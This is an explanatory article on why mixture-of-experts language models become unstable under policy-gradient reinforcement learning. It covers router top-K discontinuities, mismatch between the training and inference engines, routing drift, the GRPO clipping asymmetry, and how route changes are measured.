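# Expert-routing instability when mixture-of-experts language models are trained with policy gradients

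## How mixture-of-experts models are trained by reinforcement learning

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through only a few of them, so the model can have a very large number of parameters while the computation per token stays small. After pretraining such a model on text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to math or programming problems, a program checks them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make correct answers more probable.

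Reinforcement learning can go badly wrong with MoE models. Reward and benchmark scores rise for a few dozen or a few hundred steps, then fall sharply, sometimes permanently, which practitioners call a collapse. Several research groups attribute this to the router, the small component in each MoE layer that selects the experts for a token. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that the selection differs between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025). Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that it also shifts whenever training updates the weights (*Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2025).

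### Inside one MoE layer

Most of the published experiments use Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, or models fine-tuned from its base version. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every token uses 8 experts in each layer. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that it has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token.

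Nearly all of the model's parameters are in the experts. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that a token travels between layers as a vector of 2,048 numbers and that each expert is 768 units wide. Each expert has three weight matrices, so the 6,144 experts therefore have about 29 billion parameters in total. The 48 routers together have under 13 million, less than 0.05% of the model.

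Ma and colleagues write out the computation of a layer in the form that Qwen3 uses. The router multiplies the incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$ by its weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_r$, which gives one score (a logit) per expert:

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}_r$$

It keeps the $K$ highest logits, here 8 out of $M = 128$, and marks them in a mask of zeros and ones:

$$\mathbf{I} = \text{TopKMask}(\mathbf{s}, K), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} I_i = K$$

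A softmax over the selected logits alone turns them into gating weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i = \frac{I_i \exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} I_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The output of the layer is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gating weight:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i\, \mathcal{E}_i(\mathbf{x})$$

In a toy layer with four experts, $K = 2$, and logits of 2.00, 1.00, 0.99 and −1.00, the router keeps the first two experts, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third expert narrowly misses selection and contributes nothing. If a small disturbance raised its logit to 1.01, it would replace the second expert and receive a weight of about 0.27, so the layer's output would jump. Ma and colleagues regard this discontinuity as the key difference between MoE models and dense models, in which every token uses all the weights.

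Selection also determines which experts learn from a token. An expert that the router doesn't select receives no direct gradient from that token at that layer (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Router Drift Control*), though it may still learn from other tokens. A token's route is the set of experts selected for it at each layer, so a full route in Qwen3-30B-A3B consists of eight experts at each of 48 layers.

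Other models vary this design. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and routes each token to 4 of them. Gemma-4-26B-A4B adds a shared expert that every token passes through, and Moonlight-16B-A3B replaces the softmax with a sigmoid. All of them keep the top-$K$ selection, which is where the routing instability starts.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning the language model is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. It assigns a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens:

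$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the policy, score them, and change $\theta$ to make tokens in good responses more likely and tokens in bad ones less likely.

In each training step, the model runs over the text in three stages: rollout, recompute and update. In the main experiments of Ma and colleagues, the rollout stage uses an inference program, SGLang, to sample 8 responses to each of 256 prompts, 2,048 in all, each up to 30,720 tokens long. A verifier compares each final answer with the known solution and returns a reward. In the recompute stage, a second program, Megatron, takes the finished responses and computes the probability of every token under the weights that produced them, the old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$. In the update stage, Megatron splits the 2,048 responses into eight mini-batches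 of 256 and updates the weights once for each. SGLang then receives the new weights for the next step. In a throughput test with batches of this size, a step took eight minutes and covered about 20 million tokens, which means close to a billion top-$K$ selections in each pass over the data.

The model runs in two separate programs because generation and training place different demands on software. Generation produces one token after another, and its speed depends on how well the software manages the cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens. Training handles whole responses at once but has to compute gradients and update the weights. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) describes an early system that switches between a training engine and an inference engine, and attributes a significant gain in tokens per second to the inference engine's memory management and specialised kernels (low-level GPU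 routines). The two stages also spread the weights over the GPUs differently, so the system has to redistribute them at each switch. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind the VeRL framework in which Ma and colleagues ran their experiments, presents a method that reduces the overhead of this redistribution.

The inference and training engines do not compute exactly the same numbers, because their kernels add floating-point numbers in different orders and round differently. Many teams also generate in lower precision than they train. Jin and colleagues, for example, used an 8-bit format for rollout and a 16-bit one for training. The same weights therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two engines, which is the reason for the recompute stage. Zheng and colleagues write in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that, because of the precision gap, they typically recompute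 the old probabilities with the training engine instead of using those the inference engine returned.

Adding hardware does little to speed up generation, because the time it takes depends on the length of the responses. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common workaround, which is to use the extra hardware to sample a larger batch, then split it into mini-batches and make several updates from one round of generation. The rollout engine's weights stay fixed throughout these updates, while the training engine's weights change with every mini-batch. By the eighth mini-batch, the training engine's weights are seven updates ahead of the ones that generated the responses.

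Staleness is the gap between the policy that sampled the data and the policy being trained. In this synchronous set-up, the experimenter controls it through the number of updates per batch. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports runs with four updates per batch, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* covers one, two, four and eight, and Jin and colleagues used up to sixteen.

Asynchronous systems keep both engines busy by allowing more staleness. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, finished responses wait in a queue, the trainer takes 256 of them for each update, and the rollout engine gets new weights only after every four updates. Some systems also use partial rollout, which interrupts a long response when new weights arrive and has the new policy finish it. One response may then contain text from several versions of the model.

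### The GRPO objective

Training on data from an older policy requires a correction, which the standard objective includes. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO omits this network and instead compares responses to the same prompt with each other.

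For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 6 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response is given that response's advantage. If all eight responses were correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a GRPO variant named DAPO, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Ma and colleagues filter their prompts in a similar way.

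The correction for staleness is the token ratio, the probability of a sampled token under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})}$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ stands for the token's context, which is the prompt and everything in the response before position $t$. A token whose probability has gone from 0.30 to 0.36 has a ratio of 1.2. GRPO also uses a clipped ratio $\bar{r}_{i,t}$, which equals $r_{i,t}$ between the bounds $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ and stays at the nearer bound outside them. It multiplies both ratios by the advantage, takes the smaller product, and averages over the $T_i$ tokens of the response:

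$$L_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{r}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)$$

The objective, which training maximises, is the expected average of these terms over the group:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right]$$

The original version uses the same $\varepsilon$ for both bounds and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Many later experiments omit the penalty.

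Clipping is the work of the minimum. A common choice of bounds is $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.27$, which allows ratios between 0.8 and 1.27. When the advantage is positive, training pushes the token's probability up, and once the ratio passes 1.27 the minimum selects the clipped term, which is constant, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. When the advantage is negative, the same happens once the ratio falls below 0.8. For a token inside these limits the gradient is

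$$r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

up to the averaging factors, so the ratio multiplies the token's pull on the weights. The limits work in one direction only. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 stays in the batch and counts five times as much as it would at a ratio of 1. Nothing in the objective caps that multiplier, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues stress in their case for replacing token ratios by one ratio per response.

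This mattered little in GRPO's first application, where Shao and colleagues trained a dense 7-billion-parameter model and made a single update after each round of sampling. The current and old weights were therefore the same when they computed the gradient, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. With eight mini-batches per round, the ratios start to differ from 1 at the second mini-batch.

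The training engine normally computes both probabilities in the token ratio, even though the rollout engine generated the responses. The ratio therefore corrects for staleness but not for the numerical gap between the engines. Correcting for that gap requires a separate weight.

### Where routes can change

A token's route can change at several points in this loop. Routing mismatch occurs when the rollout engine and the training engine route a token differently even though their weights are identical. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a post-training framework, notes that small numerical differences can flip the winning experts independently at every layer and for every token. Routing drift occurs because each update alters the routers and the vectors that reach them from earlier layers, so a token in a later mini-batch may take a different route from the one it took at the recompute stage.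 (Jin and colleagues use "router drift" for any difference between rollout and training routes, including mismatch.) Asynchronous training lets drift build up over several versions of the policy while the mismatch between engines remains, and if an update interrupts a response, the early tokens may have been routed under older weights than the late ones. In all these cases, two computations of the same token's probability use partly different experts, so the ratio between them reflects that difference as well as what the policy has learned.

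## How a changed route distorts the probability ratio

The output of an MoE layer jumps when the lowest-ranked selected expert swaps places with the highest-ranked excluded one. At that moment their logits are equal, so the incoming expert takes over the gating weight $g$ of the outgoing one, and the output changes by

$$\Delta\mathbf{y} = g\,\big(\mathcal{E}_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

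This formula doesn't include the size of the disturbance, so a rounding error in the third decimal place produces the same jump as a large weight update if both cause the same swap.

### How near-ties come about

In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyze the regions formed by inputs that activate the same experts. The layer is smooth inside each region. The boundaries between regions have no volume, but the space close to them does, and nearly all of that space is near ties between just two experts. An input that moves at random almost surely leaves its region through a two-expert tie. The probability that it has left is at least $2(1-\Phi(d))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $d$ is the distance to the nearest boundary in standard deviations of the accumulated disturbance.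 This bound is 0.3% at three standard deviations and 32% at one. Rounding errors and weight updates aren't random walks, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show how strongly the chance of a route change depends on the margin at the cutoff.

Rounding in ordinary number formats can erase a small difference between two experts' router logits. Most engines compute in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 1/128 of their size (Gao and Gao, 2026, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*). The neighbours of 1.00 are 0.9961 and 1.0078. If the software stored router logits in bf16, logits of 0.999 and 1.001 would both become 1.00, and the choice between the two experts would depend on how the kernel breaks ties.

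Raising the router's precision helps only up to a point. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with training in bf16 and rollouts in an 8-bit format. The training–inference KL, which estimates how much token probabilities differ between the training and rollout engines, was highest when the router also ran in 8 bits, at about 0.004 early in training. Keeping the router in bf16 brought the KL closer to that of an all-bf16 run, and running it in 32 bits in both engines helped little more. This is probably because the router's input, computed by earlier layers, already differs slightly between the two engines.

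Weight updates can also close the margin. At a typical learning rate of $10^{-6}$, an optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by about $10^{-6}$ per step. If a router receives 2,048 numbers of size around 1, a logit may therefore shift by up to about 0.002 before any rounding, and changes in the incoming vector can shift it further.

### A worked example

Take a layer with top-2 routing. Expert A has a logit of 2.00, and experts B and C have logits close to 1.00. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and −2 for C. Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, and the layer's output $y$ is the log-odds of the sampled token, so that token's probability is $1/(1+e^{-y})$.

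In the first computation B has a logit of 1.001 and C has 0.999, so the router selects A and B. Their gating weights are 0.73 and 0.27:

$$y = 0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 2 = 1.27, \qquad p = 0.78$$

In the second computation B and C have exchanged logits, and the router selects A and C:

$$y = 0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times (-2) = 0.19, \qquad p = 0.55$$

The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.70, which is below the common lower clipping bound of 0.8, although the weights have barely changed. The ratio would have been 0.9999 if B had stayed selected while its logit fell from 1.001 to 0.999. The reverse swap, from C to B, gives a ratio of 1.42, which is above the upper bound of 1.27.

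The effect also depends on which token the model sampled. The other token's probability rises from 0.22 to 0.45 when C replaces B, a ratio of 2.06. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general relation. If two computations give a token the probabilities $p$ and $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is the log-odds under the first minus the log-odds under the second, then

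$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When a token is nearly certain, $1-p$ is close to zero, so the ratio hardly moves. The swap from B to C lowers the log-odds by 1.08, a shift that would give a ratio of 0.98 for a token that started at a probability of 0.99 and 0.36 for one that started at 0.10. Routing changes therefore distort the ratio most for uncertain tokens. In a reasoning model, these tokens often occur where the solution could go more than one way.

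The toy layer overstates the effect of a single swap in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B. With eight selected experts whose weights add up to 1, the lowest-ranked one has a weight of at most 1/8, less than half of the 0.27 in the example, and the layer's output is only one of many contributions to the final logits. In a top-1 model, however, the swap replaces the only selected expert. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) contrasts its top-1 model with dense models, where a small numerical disturbance usually changes the logits only slightly. It adds that routing errors can accumulate over a long response. They can also accumulate over layers, because a swap in one layer changes the inputs to every later router.

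Measurements on real models support the mechanism but don't show that it causes all of the distortion. Yu and colleagues loaded identical weights into two bf16 engines and compared the log-probabilities of up to 256 candidate tokens at each of 6,000 positions. They tested Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which has 24 layers and routes each token to four experts, and a dense model from the same family.

| Positions compared | Standard deviation of the difference between engines | Share of differences above 0.5 |
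|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| MoE, same experts in all 24 layers | 0.240 | 4.51% |
| MoE, different experts in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.35% |

A difference of 0.5 in log-probability means that one engine assigns the token about 1.65 times the probability the other does. Such differences are more than twice as common at positions where the routes disagree as where they agree, but even where the routes agree, they are far more common than in the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that some of this excess comes from routing disagreements on earlier tokens, which affect later positions through the model's internal state. They call routing disagreement a major amplifier rather than the sole source, and note that they observed the routes without intervening on them. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) similarly reports that the log-probability differences between its engines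 became particularly pronounced after the MoE router.

### What clipping does with the distorted ratio

Because clipping works in one direction only, the effect of a swap depends on the sign of the advantage. With bounds of 0.8 and 1.27, the two swaps in the example have these effects:

| Swap | Token ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B replaced by C | 0.70 | Gradient stays, multiplied by 0.70 | No gradient |
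| C replaced by B | 1.42 | No gradient | Gradient stays, multiplied by 1.42 |

Each expert swap thus removes the token from the update for one sign of the advantage. Clipping is meant to stop updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough, but here the swap moved its probability. Suppose the token belongs to a correct response and its ratio is 1.42. Training would have raised its probability, but clipping prevents this because a different expert happened to make the router's cutoff.

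In the other two cases the token stays in the update, but with the wrong weight. For positive advantages the error is limited, because the multiplier can't exceed 1.27. For negative advantages the ratio is limited only by the fact that a probability can't exceed 1, so it can still grow large for tokens that started out unlikely. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01 and routing changes raise its log-odds by 3, its probability becomes 0.17 and its ratio 17. Clipping would remove this token from the update if the response were correct, but in a wrong response the token would push the model's weights 17 times as hard as one with a ratio of 1.

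The asymmetry also tilts the overall update toward lowering token probabilities. If both swaps in the table were equally common, the affected tokens would have an average multiplier of 0.35 in correct responses and 0.71 in wrong ones. Updates that lower these tokens' probabilities would then keep twice as much of their normal strength as updates that raise them.

### The engine term and the staleness term

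The two probabilities in the example could come from two engines running the same weights or from one engine before and after an update. Zheng and colleagues separate these possibilities in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. Let $\mu$ stand for the policy as the rollout engine computes it and $\pi$ for the policy as the training engine computes it. The responses come from $\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, and training updates $\pi_\theta$, so the full correction for a token $y_t$ in context $c_t$ is $\pi_\theta / \mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. Multiplying and dividing by the training engine's probability under the old weights splits it in two:

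$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t)}}_{\text{engine term}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t)}}_{\text{staleness term}}$$

In an MoE model each of these probabilities also depends on a route. Let $e^{\mu}_{\text{old}}$ be the route in the rollout engine, $e^{\pi}_{\text{old}}$ the route in the training engine under the old weights, and $e^{\pi}$ the route in the training engine under the current weights. Then

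$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} = \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid c_t, e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}$$

Routing mismatch therefore affects the engine term, and routing drift affects the staleness term.

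The ordinary GRPO ratio is the staleness term alone, because the training engine recomputes the old probabilities. The engine term is hidden, but it still affects the data, since the rollout engine chose the tokens. The toy layer shows what can go wrong:

| Rollout engine | Training engine, old weights | Training engine, current weights | Engine term | Staleness term (GRPO ratio) | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
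| A, B | A, B | A, C | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A, B | A, C | A, C | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| A, B | A, C | A, B | 0.70 | 1.42 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the GRPO ratio includes the whole change. In the second, the training engine has used C from the start, so the GRPO ratio is 1 even though the policy that generated the token gave it a different probability. This is the only kind of error possible in the first mini-batch after a rollout, when every staleness term equals 1. In the third row, the current policy gives the token the same probability as the policy that generated it, yet GRPO either clips the token or weights it by 1.42. This happens because GRPO uses only one of the two errors that cancel in the full ratio.

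An implementation can instead put the rollout engine's probabilities in the denominator. The ratio then contains both the staleness term and the engine term, but clipping also acts on both, so a rounding error can remove a token's gradient before the first update. Yu and colleagues clip only the staleness term, then multiply the result by the engine term as a separate weight. Some remedies for routing instability cap this weight or discard tokens for which it is extreme.

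Gao and Gao describe a further gap that neither term covers. The optimiser stores the weights in 32 bits, but both engines run on a copy rounded to bf16, and at common learning rates most updates are too small to change the rounded values. Gao and Gao call the ratio between the 32-bit weights and the rounded copy the hidden ratio. In their runs with Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, the average absolute log ratio between the engines stayed near 0.01, while the same measure for the hidden ratio grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

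The ratio remains valid when the route changes. Importance sampling, the statistical method behind the ratio, uses the token's probability under each policy, regardless of how the network computes it. If the current policy gives the token a probability of 0.55 and the rollout policy gave it 0.78, the correct weight is about 0.70. Some accounts nevertheless call the ratio invalid, including *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, because the two probabilities come from different sub-networks. The harm comes from using only part of the ratio, as in the table, and from the objective that contains the ratio, which is accurate only when the ratios are close to 1.

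### Why the objective needs ratios close to 1

The verifier scores whole responses, but GRPO weights individual tokens. Zheng and colleagues show under what conditions this is justified. The true goal is the expected reward $R(x,y)$ of responses that the current policy would write. Since the responses come from the rollout policy, each one needs a weight:

$$\mathcal{J}^{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

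The weight of a response is the product of its full token ratios, $w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T$. This product is too volatile to use directly. If each of 30,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.001, the response would have a weight of about ten trillion. To avoid the product, write each ratio as $w_t = 1 + \delta_t$ and multiply out:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t}\delta_t + \sum_{s<t}\delta_s\delta_t + \dots \approx 1 + \sum_{t}\delta_t$$

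If all the $\delta_t$ are small enough, the products of two or more of them are negligible. The remaining sum differs from $\sum_t w_t$ only by a constant, which has no gradient. The gradient of the true objective is therefore approximately that of a token-level objective:

$$\mathcal{J}^{\text{token}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,R(x,y)\right]$$

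This is a first-order approximation, as a tangent is to a curve near the point where they touch. GRPO also departs from it by omitting the engine term and dividing by the length of each response.

Small deviations add up over a long response. With 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 1.001, the true product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.00. The gradients differ even more. Differentiating the product gives every token's gradient the multiplier $w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T$, here 2.72, while differentiating the sum gives each token only its own ratio, 1.001. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) proves a bound on this error. With $D = \sum_t |\log w_t|$, and $s_t$ for the gradient of the token's log-probability, the distance between the two gradients for one response is at most

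$$|A|\,(e^{D}-1)\sum_{t}\lVert s_t\rVert$$

where $A$ is the advantage. In the example $D$ is almost exactly 1, so the factor $e^D - 1$ is 1.72, nearly equal to the actual gap between 2.72 and 1.001.

One swap uses up much of this tolerance. The ratio of 0.70 adds 0.35 to $D$, as much as about 350 tokens at 1.001. If ten tokens in a response had this ratio and the rest had a ratio of 1, the response's true weight would be 0.03, but the first-order formula would give −1.98, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. Swaps that shift the ratios in opposite directions are less harmful. With five ratios of 0.70 and five of 1.42, the true product is 1.00, and the token-level gradient misweights only those ten tokens. The bound describes the worst case because it sums absolute values, which leaves out this cancellation. How closely real training runs approach the bound depends on how often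 routes change and whether the shifts tend to be in the same direction.

The position of a swap also matters. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an error bound in which a shift early in the response counts for more, because it affects everything the model writes afterwards. A single clipping range for all tokens is therefore loose for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why such bounds are useful. It defines the error as the true improvement in expected reward minus the improvement the token-level objective predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the bound on the error, the true expected reward must rise. Otherwise, an update that improves the objective may make the model worse.

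The derivation qualifies an earlier claim by the same research team. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng and colleagues called the GRPO objective ill-posed, arguing that importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, but each next-token distribution supplies only one. Under the later derivation, token ratios are a legitimate approximation as long as the engines agree closely and the data are fresh. Both papers argue that expert routing makes these conditions harder to meet in MoE models. Clipping addresses only part of the problem, since it usually acts on the staleness term and leaves the engine term unchanged.

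The routes can differ even when the ratio is exactly 1. Jin and colleagues construct a case in which two routes differ by one expert and the two experts produce the same output. In the toy layer, this would happen if C also output 2. Replacing B with C would leave the token's probability at 0.78, but the gradient would train C instead of B. Detecting such a change therefore requires recording and comparing the experts selected in both computations.

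## Measuring how often routes change

Distinguishing routing mismatch from routing drift requires three sets of routes for the same tokens: one from the rollout engine, one from the training engine at the recompute stage, and one from the training engine after a weight update. Differences between the first and second sets are mismatch, and differences between the second and third are drift.

As an invented example, take one token in a model with four MoE layers and top-2 routing:

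| Layer | Rollout engine | Training engine, old weights | Training engine, after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 3, 8 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 | 2, 5 |

Mismatch changes the route in layers 2 and 4, and drift changes it in layers 3 and 4. A direct comparison of the rollout with the updated policy would show changes only in layers 2 and 3, because in layer 4 the update happened to restore the rollout engine's choice. Jin and colleagues score whole responses with this kind of comparison, which measures the combined effect of mismatch and drift but can't attribute it to either cause.

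### Recording the routes

The rollout engine has to save its expert choices as it generates, and the training engine then has to process exactly the same responses, since different text would produce different routes. According to *Miles v0.1*, SGLang can return the selected experts along with the tokens, in an array of (tokens − 1) × layers × $K$ 32-bit integers. The final token has no entry because the engine never feeds it back into the model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this is 384 integers, or about 1.5 kilobytes, per token. A response of 30,000 tokens needs 46 megabytes and a batch of 20 million tokens needs about 31 gigabytes, so it makes sense to count route changes on a random sample of responses.

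Recording errors can look like routing changes. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes an implementation that shifted every recorded route by one position, so that each token received its neighbour's experts. The software appeared to work normally, and only a direct comparison of the recorded experts with the model's own choices revealed the error. The paper checks for this error by measuring how many experts the two sets share and how often their top-ranked experts agree. Rounding mostly affects experts near the cutoff, so in a model that selects eight experts, the top-ranked one should almost always agree. Two unrelated routes through a layer with 128 experts would share, on average, only 0.5 of their eight experts.

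The same project also lost some routes entirely. Coverage fell as responses grew longer, and the system had captured only 24% of the routes when the developers diagnosed the fault. Counts of route changes from such a recording would mostly describe the early parts of responses.

In asynchronous training, isolating mismatch requires a saved copy of the weights that generated each response. With partial rollout, the engine normally reprocesses the unfinished response under the new weights. Ma and colleagues point out that this gives the response's early tokens a second set of routes. An experimenter who keeps only the second set loses the routes used to generate those tokens.

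### Counting route changes

Let $E_{t,l}$ and $E'_{t,l}$ be the sets of $K$ experts that two passes select for token $t$ in layer $l$, and let $c_{t,l}$ be 1 if the sets differ and 0 if they are the same. With $N$ tokens and $L$ layers, the share of routers that disagree is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} c_{t,l}$$

"Router" here means one routing decision, for one token in one layer. The mean number of disagreeing routers per token is $L\rho$. The share of tokens with any disagreement is

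$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L} c_{t,l} > 0\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The share of expert selections that differ is a separate quantity:

$$\frac{1}{NLK}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(K - |E_{t,l}\cap E'_{t,l}|\big)$$

In the example above, 50% of the routers disagree but only 25% of the expert selections differ, because each disagreeing router replaces one of its two experts. With $K = 8$, if 10% of the routers disagree, between 1.25% and 10% of the expert selections differ.

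The share of affected tokens is a coarse measure in a deep model. *PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines router drift, which corresponds to routing drift here, as any difference between a token's full routes under the old and current policies. Under this definition, the distance between two routes is 1 whether one layer changed or all of them did, and 0 if none did. The paper therefore uses a softer, layer-by-layer version for training.

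Counts of changed expert sets also miss changes in the gating weights. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much the router's scores have changed for the experts that the old policy selected. This measure can show a shift before the set of selected experts changes.

### Measuring the effect on probabilities

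Route counts don't show how much a change matters, so Ma and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the two engines assign to each sampled token. Let $v_t$ be the training engine's probability divided by the rollout engine's under the same weights, which is the engine term from the previous section. They estimate the training–inference KL with a formula known as k3:

$$\widehat{D}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(v_t - 1 - \log v_t\big)$$

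where $T$ is the set of response tokens. The average of $-\log v_t$ alone would also estimate the KL, but some of its terms are positive and others negative, which makes it noisy. Adding $v_t - 1$ makes every term zero or positive. It leaves the expected value unchanged, because $v_t$ averages 1 when the tokens come from the rollout engine's full distribution. The calculation therefore needs the raw probabilities from the sampling step, before any later adjustment.

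For ratios near 1, each term is about half the square of $\log v_t$. A ratio of 0.70 contributes 0.057, and a ratio of 1.42 contributes 0.069. A ratio of 17 contributes 13.2, about as much as 190 tokens with a ratio of 1.42, so a few outliers can dominate the average.

The extreme-token fraction counts outliers directly. It is the share of tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of $\tau$ in either direction:

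$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}\left[\max\left(v_t, \frac{1}{v_t}\right) > \tau\right]$$

A scatter plot of one engine's probabilities against the other's shows the same gap. If the engines agreed perfectly, all points would lie on the diagonal. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes such plots as its main diagnostic.

Both the KL and $F(\tau)$ depend on how certain the model is, which complicates comparisons between models or over a training run. Yu and colleagues measured the gap between engines in log-odds on about 12 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. The gap's typical size varied by less than a factor of two between uncertain and nearly certain tokens, while the typical size of $\log v_t$ varied by a factor of about 300,000. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.30, the token counts as extreme at $\tau = 2$ once the rollout engine's odds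 are lower by a factor of 2.4. At a probability of 0.90, the factor has to be 11. The KL and $F(2)$ can therefore fall as a model grows more certain during training, even if the log-odds gap between engines stays the same.

### Mismatch between engines

Ma and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of mismatch. They used SGLang to generate responses to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, totaling about 20 million tokens, then ran the responses through Megatron with the same weights. They also included the prompt tokens when comparing routes. About 10% of the routers selected different experts in the two engines, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. On average, the selected experts differed at about 6 routers per token.

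These figures are slightly inconsistent. A share of 10% over 48 layers means 4.8 disagreeing routers per token, while 6 per token would mean 12.5%. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Ma and colleagues also averaged within each response first, so short responses could have counted for more than their share of tokens. The figure of 6 may instead count replaced experts, some of them in the same router.

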